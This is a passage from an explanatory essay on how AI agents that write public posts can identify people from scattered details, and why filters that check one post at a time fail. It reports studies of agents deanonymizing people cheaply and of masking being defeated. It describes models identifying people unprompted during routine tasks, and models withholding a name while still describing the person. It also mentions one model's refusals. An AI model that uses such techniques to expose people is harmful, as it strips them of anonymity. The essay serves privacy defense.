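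Refusing to answer can also reveal the secret. In another example, which Shmatikov credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the total of three private numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be less than 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would leave many possible combinations, and the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The largest must therefore be 5, so all three numbers are 5. According to Krishnaram Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, an attacker could exploit some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

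Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The auditor decides whether to refuse a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers. The user has the same information, so they could have predicted the refusal and learn nothing from it. However, the auditor has to refuse more often. After releasing a total of 15, it would have to refuse the question about the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because they might all be 5 and the answer would then reveal them. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a method that works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account in later decisions.

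An agent that replies to comments can make the same mistake. Suppose a reader of the birdwatching blog tries to guess the tester's employer, naming one company after another. If the agent truthfully rules out three companies but declines to comment on Brackwater Optics, the reader can infer that the tester works there. An agent following the 2005 rule would decline to discuss the tester's employer, whichever company the reader named.

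### A budget for privacy loss

*Differential privacy*, a definition dating from 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect what a database owner publishes. A procedure A that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

*Pr[A(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) in S]*

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is 1.105. The owner can achieve this for a count, such as the number of patients with asthma, by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a hospital with thousands of asthma patients, but it makes the count useless for a clinic with four.

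The guarantee weakens predictably as releases add up. If one answer can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and another by e^ε₂, the two together can shift them by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The owner can therefore set a total budget and subtract the ε of each answer. Ten answers at 0.1 use up a budget of 1. Ganta and colleagues show that the protection holds whatever else a reader knows, even under slightly relaxed versions of the definition. A reader's conclusions about Alice would be nearly the same whether or not her record was in the database.

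Simple addition often overstates the total privacy loss. A thousand answers at ε = 0.01 add up to 10, but a tighter formula, advanced composition, gives a total of about 1.8 if the owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a worse loss. Until 2016, the proofs behind both methods assumed that the owner had fixed the number of questions and the ε of each in advance, whereas real analysts decide what to ask next after seeing the last answer.

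Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, dealt with that case by defining two kinds of running tally. A *privacy odometer* reports, after each answer, an upper limit on the loss so far. A *privacy filter* has a fixed budget and stops the analysis before the loss exceeds it. Unlike the outbound filters discussed earlier, it doesn't check text. Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works for both. *DDUO* (2021), which describes software that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, notes that under simple addition, choosing each ε along the way does not increase the limit on total loss.

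The tighter formula doesn't always give a valid limit when applied to whatever values the analyst happened to choose. Rogers and colleagues still found a filter whose limit comes close to the formula's. They also proved that an odometer's limit must sometimes be slightly looser, because it has to hold whenever the analyst might stop.

The citywide bits of the previous section can be added up like a budget of this kind, but their sum can be too low, as it is if few of Brackwater's staff live in Lower Quay. A filter that relied on that sum could let through a post that it should have stopped. A sum of ε values avoids this problem because it is an upper limit on the loss no matter how the answers are related.

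### Why noise doesn't suit prose

An ε budget would not work for the birdwatching agent. An agent that reports the tester's employer truthfully names Brackwater with probability 1 if the tester works there and 0 if the tester works elsewhere. No multiple of 0 reaches 1, so no finite ε satisfies the definition, and the first post alone would exceed any budget.

To stay within a privacy budget, the agent would sometimes have to lie. The basic method for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the tester works at Brackwater, is *randomised response*, which gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. The agent would give the false answer 27% of the time at ε = 1, and almost half the time at ε = 0.1. To be wrong only once in a hundred posts, it would need an ε of about 4.6, and a single post could then shift the odds that the tester works there by a factor of 99.

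Noise works for totals because a slightly wrong total is still useful. The agent could safely add noise to the number of people who had downloaded a new version of the app. But a post about one person doesn't average over many people, so changing that person's employer would just make the post wrong. Sweeney similarly objected that adding noise to individual records often destroyed their integrity. Generalisation carries over to prose more easily, since "our tester is in their forties" is vague but true.

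### How published text differs from a table

The clinic could reach k = 3 because it held all seven records and could count them. The agent has a record of only one tester and none of the other people who are 41 and live in Lower Quay, so it can't widen their records or check how many share a value. It also can't predict which columns the table will eventually have, because it hasn't yet decided what to write next month.

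The methods for tables also rely on a list of quasi-identifiers. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* defines these as the columns that the publisher assumes an attacker knows. *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* (Bettini, Wang and Jajodia, 2006) found that the definition had stayed mostly informal and that researchers understood it differently. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the publisher can pick the right columns, and accepts that people will be easier to identify if the publisher gets them wrong.

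Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov rejected that assumption in a 2010 column for Communications of the ACM. In their view, "quasi-identifier" has no technical meaning, because any fact that differs between people can help to identify someone when combined with others. Their examples are the books a person has read and the clothes in a wardrobe. A long enough list of books identifies its reader, even though no single book does. The facts need to stay fairly stable over time and be numerous and detailed enough that hardly any two people match. Researchers had already re-identified people from their search queries and the films they had watched, neither of which would have been on a typical list of quasi-identifiers.

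The four posts about the tester support this argument. A filter with a standard list might check for the employer, the neighbourhood and the age. It would probably miss the heron icon, although the tester may have posted the same drawing under their own name. It might also miss the power cut. The electricity company announces which streets lost power, so a reader can work out where the tester lives even if the agent leaves out the neighbourhood.

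Narayanan and Shmatikov's argument still allows some facts to be more dangerous than others, so a filter can reasonably treat a full birth date more strictly than a year of birth. But it can't safely ignore a fact just because it belongs to a harmless category, since a later post may add details that, combined with that fact, identify the person.

Sweeney aimed mainly to protect against attacks the publisher can foresee, but an agent can't foresee what every reader of a public blog will know. Differential privacy needs no assumption about what readers know, but Narayanan and Shmatikov, who favour it, say it offers no universal method for releasing data. It can't handle true statements about one person, for example. The remaining option is to count how many people in the world fit what the agent has published, which Sweeney set aside in 2002.

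## How well can AI agents identify people from scattered details?

Sweeney bought a voter list to find Governor Weld, and a trained journalist identified the researcher in OLAF's press release. An AI agent can now do much of this work for a few dollars. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave an agent simulated phone-location data built around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agent correctly named 18 of them, averaging $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The researchers argue that such prices strengthen the case that identification is "reasonably likely", the GDPR's test for personal data.

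People who design a filter for a public blog therefore have to assume that any reader may have such an agent, even a neighbour with a grudge and no research skills. The agent that writes the blog has similar abilities and can also read the project's private chat. It may work out who the tester is without anyone asking, and then publish part of what it found.

### Clues spread over one person's posts

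Most tests give an agent one long text or profile. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, instead spread clues over a series of posts, as happened to the birdwatching app's tester. They invented 50 social media users, each with a hidden profile of 28 facts, such as home address, occupation and health. A language model then wrote ten ordinary-looking posts per user and planted clues to some of these facts in the captions and pictures. The 500 posts contained clues to 781 facts, about 16 per user.

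For 8% of these facts, a post contains the answer or something close to it. A reader can infer another 28.6% from a single post, but needs several posts for the remaining 63.4%. Peng and colleagues modelled the posts on patterns in 318 real Rednote and Instagram accounts, but they did not set out to measure how common such leaks are. Their labels are also inconsistent. A separate difficulty rating puts only 50.7% of the facts in the several-posts class, although the two definitions of that class look the same.

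The researchers scored each system by how exactly it recovered the facts, and gave sensitive facts more weight:

*exposure score = sum of (exactness × sensitivity) ÷ sum of sensitivities*

Exactness runs from 0 to 1 and sensitivity from 1 to 5. Suppose some posts reveal an employer, with a sensitivity of 2, and a home address, with a sensitivity of 4. If a system identifies the employer exactly but finds only the district of the home, its exactness might be 1 for the employer and 0.5 for the address. Its score would then be (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

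| System | Facts in the text of one post | Facts spread over several posts |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads all the text at once, without pictures | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Model that reads each post separately, with pictures, and then merges the results | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Single agent with all posts, pictures, web search and maps | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Argus, the researchers' own system, without its memory | not reported | 0.38 |
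| Argus with its memory | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The model that read each post separately lost more than half its score when the clues were spread out. The single agent did better, but it also had search and map tools, so its lead doesn't come only from reading the posts together. Comparing the last two rows comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. Argus keeps a record of clues and unconfirmed guesses, each linked to the post it came from, and revisits a guess when a later post is relevant to it. Without this record, it did no better than the single agent on spread-out facts.

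In one example, a photo showed the name of a housing estate, but several cities have an estate with that name. A later photo showed the name of a district. Argus had kept the first clue as an open question, so it could now use the district to work out which city the estate was in. The single agent found both clues but did not connect them.

In the hardest cases in Peng and colleagues' benchmark, it often takes several posts to establish a single fact, whereas the posts about the tester state each fact outright. For example, the birdwatching agent might never have named Lower Quay, but mentioned one week that the tester hears the ferry horn from home and the next week that a street market had blocked the tester's front door. Together, the two remarks might be enough to work out the neighbourhood. A filter that recorded only what each post states would miss this, even if it remembered every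 post.

The scores measure how much of a profile a system could reconstruct, so a high score doesn't mean it could name a real person. The posts were also unusually revealing. Ten posts leaked about 16 facts, while the agent's four revealing posts were among dozens of others. GPT-5.5, the language model that did the scoring, was also the main model inside Argus, but the ranking of the main systems stayed the same when people rescored a tenth of the facts by hand.

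### How identification grows with each detail

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how extra details help identify people, using Reddit conversations about films. They took 9,781 people who had posted in both Reddit's largest film community and smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. Language models then tried to pair the accounts using only the films mentioned, the dates and the apparent ratings. At a setting where nine in ten matches were correct, the system matched 3.1% of people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

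The result supports Narayanan and Shmatikov's argument that almost any fact can help to identify someone once there are enough of them.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix film ratings that Narayanan and Shmatikov had made famous. They gave an agent a few of one customer's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that customer among 1,000 anonymous records. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. The Reddit task was harder because it had almost ten times as many candidates and the models had to guess the ratings from prose.

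Many people can still be identified when the pool of candidates is much larger. Lermen and colleagues also matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. When they increased the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people matched fell from 68.3% to 55.2%, again with nine in ten matches correct.

Details from separate conversations can be combined to identify someone, just as details from separate posts can. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names and email addresses masked. The agent correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of several events. None of these would have been enough alone. From most of the other conversations, the agent could identify only a broad group.

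### Putting a name to an interview

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 scientists among them and found 24 who had discussed published work. An agent with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications, in about four minutes and for less than 50 cents each. A publication with several authors leaves several possible interviewees, but some of the six cases involved a thesis, which has one author. Lermen and colleagues later named nine of 33 scientists in the same collection. Neither Li nor Lermen's team had a list of the right answers, so they had to judge their matches by hand.

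Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may not have understood it that way, since the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, created fictional interviews with real people so that they could check identifications against known answers. They chose 822 people who had taken questions from the public in a Reddit forum under their own identities, and collected facts from web pages they had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. About half of the collected facts came up in the interviews. Thirty people who read a mixture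 of these interviews and real ones could not tell them apart.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and web search. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards.

An answer counted as correct if the right name was anywhere among its suggestions, so the scores make the task look easier than it would be for a reader who had to pick the right one. However, the better models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were right. Across six configurations with web search, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. Counting only high-confidence names, Kimi K3 still covered 39.4% of the interviews.

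The models failed mostly because their searches did not turn up the person's name. When the right name appeared in the results, they identified the person 91.2% of the time, but no configuration found the name for more than 53.3% of the interviews. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

Newer models can sometimes identify a writer from even less. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Success depended heavily on how much of someone's writing a model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised fewer than 2% of texts by authors it described as completely unfamiliar.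 The agent writes the birdwatching posts in its own words, so the tester's writing style could identify them mainly if the agent quotes the tester's messages.

### What remains after masking

Wen and Li then tried to protect the interviews. They sampled 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had solved, ranging from those solved by only one to those solved by all 12. Without protection, the 12 configurations averaged 75.1% on this sample. That is well above the best result for all 822 interviews, because the sample excludes the interviews that no configuration had solved.

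| Change to the interviews | Average accuracy of the 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names and other entities masked | 62.0% |
| Names and other entities masked, then the text reworded | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages reworded | 48.4% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

The masking tool looked for fixed categories of named things. After it had run, Kimi K3 alone still identified 85.3% of the people in the sample, so the figure for all 12 models combined may be higher. According to Wen and Li, the identifying information was in ordinary wording, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a length of time.

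Removing identifying passages worked better than masking. Wen and Li trained a small model to find these passages, using examples that another model had marked after studying the earlier attacks. The small model removed 2.64% of the text, while masking changed only 0.42%, so some of the extra protection may come from deleting more. Still, an agent that can identify people can evidently also help find the words that identify them.

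False details did about as well and changed only 0.85% of the text. They defeated all 12 configurations on 44 of the 143 interviews. Several models flagged the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. A truthful agent can't use this method. Wen and Li did not test generalisation, the obvious alternative for a blog.

### Identifying someone without being asked

An agent can also identify someone while doing an ordinary task. To test this, Ko and colleagues made up pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one that gave each person's identity. Exactly one person appeared in both. In the harmless version of the test, the user asked a routine business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 nevertheless matched the person across the tables in 16 of 20 cases for two kinds of data and in 14 of 20 for a third. GPT-5 did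 so in zero to five of 20 cases.

The researchers then added an instruction to protect privacy. They measured how often the models still made the match and how well they completed the task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Request and model | Matches before | Matches after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Harmless question, GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
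| Harmless question, Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Find a particular person, o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Find a particular person, GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Find a particular person, Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Claude 4.5's score fell most when the user asked it to find a particular person. Ko and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusals, but a model can hardly find someone while protecting their identity. The drop on harmless questions, 0.05 to 0.10 points, is a fairer measure of the loss.

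These tables were tiny, and the tasks required the model to use both of them, so the percentages don't predict how often a working agent would identify a real person. But an agent that writes a development blog has access to similar material. If someone asked it which phones crash most often, it might compare crash reports with the project's chat, notice that one report came from the tester's work phone, and mention the tester's employer in its next post.

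Instructions were less dependable when the models could search the web. When Wen and Li told their 12 configurations not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 original interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. No change to the text reduced accuracy as much, but the effect of the instruction varied greatly between models. Accuracy fell to 0% for two configurations but rose from 42.7% to 47.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

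Some models that gave no name had found the right one. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the right one had appeared in its search results. In 58%, the model withheld the name but described the person, often with their occupation, institution and research area. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0%, but its searches returned the right name for 62% of the interviews.

A publishing agent with such an instruction might therefore never name the tester, but still have the tester's identity available when it writes the next post. A filter that checked only for the name would miss a job title or department that the agent had picked up. The instruction also has no effect on readers, who choose what to tell their own agents.

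### What an agent can add to a name

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different task. It gave an agent a person's full name and institution, so k was already 1, and measured how many more facts the agent could collect. Someone like Shambaugh, whom a post has already named, faces this danger.

The version using Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for facts about 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. It found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, and cost less than $3 per person. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. In a second study, a version using GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts per person in six minutes for 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. The volunteers checked the results about themselves, and 92% of the facts were correct.

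One volunteer's posts included restaurant visits and tagged locations in two cities. The agent used these to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income, none of which any single post had revealed. Combining details can therefore reveal more about a person even after their name is public. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the exposure they measured as a potential upper bound, because half of their participants were scholars, who tend to have a lot of information about them online.

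### Who took part in the tests

The same problem affects most of the studies that tried to name people. Everyone in the 822 fictional interviews had volunteered information about themselves on the public internet, and Wen and Li warn against reading their results as estimates for the whole population. Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent summaries of what 338 Hacker News users had posted, and it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. But all 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, though the researchers removed the links before the test. Ko and colleagues' agent named ten people from 40 old AOL search histories, which the team had selected because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or niche interests.

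Results differ greatly in less selective samples. When Wen and Li ran a search agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, only 43, or 3.4%, produced a match that held up under repeated checks, and nobody knows how many of those matches are correct. Stronger agents could probably find more matches, since most of this work used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

Thees and colleagues did not screen their 43 volunteers for online presence, and their agent still named 42% of them. But 33 of the volunteers appeared by name on a company website, and the agent had location data that pointed to each person's home, which is close to a direct identifier.

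Well-known people aren't necessarily easier to identify. In the fictional interviews, the configurations confidently and correctly named professors 51% of the time on average, but actors only 6%. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution, field and publications are easy to search and together fit one person, while many actors share the credits of the same film.

Models also named the wrong person more often when the target was an actor. Of the names they marked as high confidence, 90% were right for professors and only 48% for actors. Lermen and colleagues had argued that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the easy targets in their tests. The figures for actors cast some doubt on that, although they include weaker models that misjudged their own confidence. An agent that can't identify the tester may instead name one of the tester's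 colleagues.

The choice of people probably makes the published rates too high for the average person, but the use of older models lowers them. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the people in the sample of 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

The chance that a stranger's agent would name the tester depends largely on what else about the tester is online, which a reader can't tell from the four posts. None of these rates measures that chance.

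## Why does a filter that reads one post at a time miss the identification?

A filter that checks each of the agent's posts separately can miss the tester's identification for two reasons. It may search only for certain types of detail, and it has no record of what the agent has already published. Better software can largely solve the first problem but not the second, because a post may identify the tester only when combined with details from another post.

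### How an entity detector reads a post

Many filters rely on an *entity detector*, a program that finds and labels particular types of detail in a text. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026), a paper on masking personal details in chatbot conversations, calls Microsoft's Presidio the most widely adopted open-source tool of this kind. NVIDIA explains how to run Presidio on a language model's output, with a list of the types of detail to look for and a minimum confidence score.

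The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows that the program takes one text and goes through these steps:

1. A small language model splits the text into words and labels the names of people, places and other things. This is called *named-entity recognition*.
2. A set of *recognisers* searches for particular types of detail. Some look for a pattern, such as the format of a phone number. Others use the labels from the first step.
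3. Nearby words can raise the confidence score of a match. For example, a nine-digit number is more likely to be a driving licence number if the word "licence" is close to it.
4. The program removes duplicates, matches with low scores, and any words that the operator has chosen to allow.

Presidio outputs a list of matches, each with a type, a position and a score. The operator can then block the post or have a second program replace the matches with placeholders. Presidio carries nothing over from one text to the next. The operator can supply extra context words with a post, but these affect only the scores of matches in that post.

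Microsoft's glossary defines an entity as text that can "directly identify an individual", which is roughly a direct identifier. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* has a slightly broader list, which includes places, dates and nationalities as well as names, email addresses and many official numbers, but not employers, ages or usernames.

Presidio might therefore flag Lower Quay as a place and "last week" as a date, but it would probably miss tarn_otter. Whether it would catch Brackwater Optics depends on the version and settings. For the bug report *Transformer model may be ignoring general entity types*, michhar (2024) ran Presidio on an invented paragraph about a woman. The default set-up masked her name, phone number and address but left her employer's name. One of Presidio's developers replied that the program ignored organisations by default because its standard model often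 labelled them wrongly. Presidio's *Changelog* (2026) records a July 2025 change to how the program handles ignored labels, so newer versions may behave differently.

### "Works nights at the hospital"

An entity detector can miss an identification even when all the details are in one post. Suppose the agent writes, "Our translator is 34 and works nights at the hospital." Readers already know that the translator lives in a small town with one hospital. If 60 people work nights there, and their ages are spread evenly over 40 years, only one or two of them are 34.

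"The hospital" is an ordinary noun and "34" is a number, so named-entity recognition has no name to label. The program may label "34" or "nights" as a time expression, but the operator would learn only that the post mentions a time. None of Presidio's steps estimates how many people fit the whole sentence.

A more recent detector, OpenAI's Privacy Filter (2026), has the same gap. This small model uses the surrounding text to judge whether a detail concerns a private person. It looks for eight types of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test, it found 98% of the labelled details, and 94% of the details it flagged were correct. These figures don't measure whether the remaining text still identifies someone. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and warns of errors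 in short texts, such as the birdwatching agent's posts.

This gap helps explain why masking gave only limited protection in Wen and Li's tests. Operators can narrow it by adding recognisers. Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* shows how to add one for titles such as "Professor", and an operator could do the same for ages. Since February 2026, Presidio has also supported using any company's large language model as a recogniser. An operator could ask such a model how many people a post might describe, and it might well detect the problem with the translator.

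### The same post after two histories

Suppose a filter always correctly counts the people who fit a single post. The operator wants at least 20 people to fit everything the blog has revealed about the tester. The agent drafts a simpler version of its third post: "Our tester is 41 and still checks every screen by hand."

If the blog has revealed nothing else, the post fits about 25,000 adults in Port Ellery and is harmless. If the blog has already named Brackwater Optics and Lower Quay, those details fit about 40 people, and the post narrows them to about two. The post's text is the same in both cases, so a filter that reads only that post cannot distinguish them.

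Call the draft *p* and the posts published before it the history, *h*. Whether it is safe to publish *p* depends on both *h* and *p*. A stateless filter's verdict, *f(p)*, depends only on *p*, so it must be the same after both histories:

- If *f(p)* is "publish", the filter lets through the post that exposes the tester.
- If *f(p)* is "block", the filter stops the post when it would have been harmless.

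This holds however the filter reaches its verdict, even if it decides at random. If it publishes *p* with probability *q*, it makes a mistake with probability *q* after the dangerous history and 1 − *q* after the harmless one, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A filter with access to the history could bring both to 0.

Entity detectors also have to balance flagging harmless text against missing personal details, a trade-off Microsoft describes. A more accurate recogniser can reduce both errors, but reading the draft about the tester's age more accurately can't, because the draft is the same after both histories. Rewriting has the same limitation as blocking. A stateless filter could change "41" to "in their forties", but it would make that change after both histories or neither.

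### Whichever detail comes last

The age completes the identification here only because it comes last. The table below uses the same shares as before and assumes the details are independent.

| Already published | People who fit | Next detail | People who fit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and neighbourhood | 40 | Age | About 2 |
| Employer and age | 50 | Neighbourhood | About 2 |
| Neighbourhood and age | 500 | Employer | About 2 |

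Any one or two of these details pass the operator's limit of 20, but all three together fail it, whatever their order. The agent's actual third post was worse because it said the tester had turned 41 "last week". That birthday and the employer would leave only about two people, even without the neighbourhood.

The username in the fourth post can also reveal the employer if the tester once mentioned working at Brackwater while posting as tarn_otter and a reader finds that remark.

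The operator could still always block one type of detail. Blocking ages would have protected the tester in this example, since 40 people would still fit. But the agent might next mention a hobby that only one resident in 50 shares, and the tester would then probably be the only match or one of two.

Over time, an agent may publish every post that its filter allows. A stateless filter is therefore safe only if all the posts it would allow about a person are safe together. In a city of 1,000,000 adults, a limit of 20 people allows the blog to reveal 15.6 bits about the tester. The employer and neighbourhood use 14.6 of them, which leaves one bit, enough for a single fact that half the city shares.

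An operator could work within this limit by approving a short list of facts about the tester and permanently blocking all others. This is reasonable for one volunteer the operator knows well, but much harder for an agent that writes about many people, because the operator can't approve facts the agent hasn't learned yet.

Making the limit for each post stricter only delays the problem. Suppose a filter allows a fact only if at least a share *s* of the city's *n* adults fit it. If the facts are independent, the number needed to leave one expected match besides the tester is

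*number of facts = log n ÷ log(1/s)*

In Port Ellery, three facts are enough to identify one person if each fits 1% of adults, and six are enough if each fits 10%. Even if each fact fits half the city, 20 are enough, and an agent that reveals one a day would reveal all 20 in under three weeks.

### The price of blocking everything

A cautious operator might block every quasi-identifier to avoid missing the identification. How much this would disrupt ordinary posting depends on how often these details appear in posts that have nothing to do with the tester. Posts on a birdwatching blog contain the names of marshes and nature reserves, bug reports for particular makes of phone, and thanks to users by username.

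The next table uses invented numbers to show how the costs could add up. They are for a month in which the agent publishes 60 posts, including the four about the tester.

| | Filter blocks every company, place, age and username | Filter blocks only those that describe a person |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about the tester blocked | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other posts blocked | 35 of 56 | 10 of 56 |
| Share of all posts blocked | 65% | 23% |

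A filter with the full history could have allowed the first two posts about the tester and stopped the third. It might also have had to stop the fourth, depending on what tarn_otter has posted elsewhere. The broad filter therefore blocks 39 posts to prevent one or two. The narrower filter blocks only 14, but nearly all of them are harmless, such as thanks to volunteers who are happy for the blog to mention them.

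The operator could instead have a person check the posts that the filter flags. Checking 39 posts a month at three minutes each would take about two hours. The reviewer would need to know what the blog had already said about the tester, because a reviewer who saw only the flagged draft would face the same choice as a stateless filter.

### Risks that a reviewer could see

The formal argument compares identical drafts after different histories, and leaves open whether a careful reviewer should have objected to the earlier posts. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer this by distinguishing *cumulative* risk from *compositional* harm. Risk is cumulative if each step adds some danger that a reviewer of that step could notice, whereas harm is compositional if a reviewer would rightly find nothing wrong with any single step.

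KC and colleagues' main example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. The person tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot stores this in its memory. Later, the chatbot helps them fill in an insurance form, drafting answers that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that each step can be lawful even when the steps together defeat the protection the law intended.

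They set three conditions for compositional harm:

- Each step is lawful in itself.
- Each step is necessary for the harm.
- Together, the steps carry information out of the setting where someone shared it, against the rules or expectations of that setting, with a real effect on the person.

The posts about the tester clearly meet the last condition if they lead to identification. The agent learned the facts in the project's chat and published them on the open web, even though the tester had asked for anonymity.

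It is less clear that each post is acceptable in itself. Each one meets the operator's limit of 20 people, because each detail (working at Brackwater, living in Lower Quay, being 41) fits thousands of people. But a stricter reviewer could object to the first post, which cuts the number of people who fit from 1,000,000 to 2,000 and uses a fact from a private chat. By that standard, the risk accumulates with each post.

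Indirect clues, such as the remarks about the ferry horn and the street market, fit the compositional description better because a reviewer would have little reason to block either remark.

The requirement that every step be necessary causes a different problem, because it excludes some cases in which the blog identifies the tester. The requirement is met if the blog reveals only the employer, neighbourhood and age in years, since leaving out any one of them keeps at least 40 people in the anonymity set. But if the agent publishes six facts and any four would identify the tester, no single fact is necessary. The definition would not count the result as compositional harm, even though the tester is just as exposed. Long-running blogs are likely to reveal more facts than a reader needs to identify someone, so the definition is too narrow for them. *Beyond Disclosure* is a legal argument and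 reports no experiments that would show how common either pattern is.

KC and colleagues propose that systems record the setting in which they received each piece of information and restrict its use elsewhere. An outbound filter could apply such a rule without remembering any earlier posts, by blocking personal facts that came from the private chat. This would have stopped all four posts about the tester, but also harmless posts, as the formal argument implies. It would not block facts that the agent found in public, such as Shambaugh's contribution history.

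### A capable model without the history

A large language model can judge a draft much better than a pattern-matching program can, but it is just as stateless if it receives only the draft. Panjwani lists four existing systems for masking personal details, and all four treat each message separately, including one that uses a language model as its filter.

Panjwani gives the example of a bank customer who tells a chatbot their name, city, employer and income in separate messages. Panjwani says none of these messages would trigger an ordinary filter, but Presidio, which is one such filter, looks for names and cities. The employer and income are better examples of what such a filter could miss.

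A model might infer from the words "our tester" in a draft that the blog has mentioned this person before. It could then be more cautious, but its caution would be the same no matter what the earlier posts had revealed. A model that looked up the blog before each decision would no longer be stateless, because its decision would depend on what it found there.

A filter with access to earlier posts can still miss the identification. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can read up to 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once, which is easily enough for a month of short posts. But it would still label the same eight types of detail, and its output wouldn't show that an employer in one post and an age in another describe the same person.

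### When a filter forgets

A filter that does keep a history can lose it. Panjwani's system keeps personal details and its table of replacement names only until the conversation ends. That suits its purpose of hiding a user's details from the outside company that runs the chatbot's model. But a blog's readers can still find a post months later. If a filter's memory lasted only until the agent restarted, and the agent restarted every night, it would check each of four posts made on four different days against an empty record.

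An agent can also lose earlier information while it is running. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the window fills up, agent software often drops older text or replaces it with a summary. A summary of the first post about the tester might read "tester found the crash", with no mention of Brackwater Optics. A filter that relied on this summary would treat the next post as if the blog had never named the employer.

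The formal argument therefore applies to any filter whose memory is the same after a harmless history as after a dangerous one. A summary that keeps a project on track may leave out the facts a filter needs, because a person's employer or birthday rarely matters to the next bug fix. To avoid this, the filter has to store facts about people separately from the agent's working context and keep them for as long as readers can find the posts.

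## Can software estimate how many people fit what has been published?

A filter that stores every fact a blog has published about a person still has to work out how many people fit those facts. The birdwatching agent has no list of Port Ellery's residents to count. But language models have been trained on many census figures and surveys, and researchers have started using these models to estimate how many people fit a set of facts.

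### How BRANCH works

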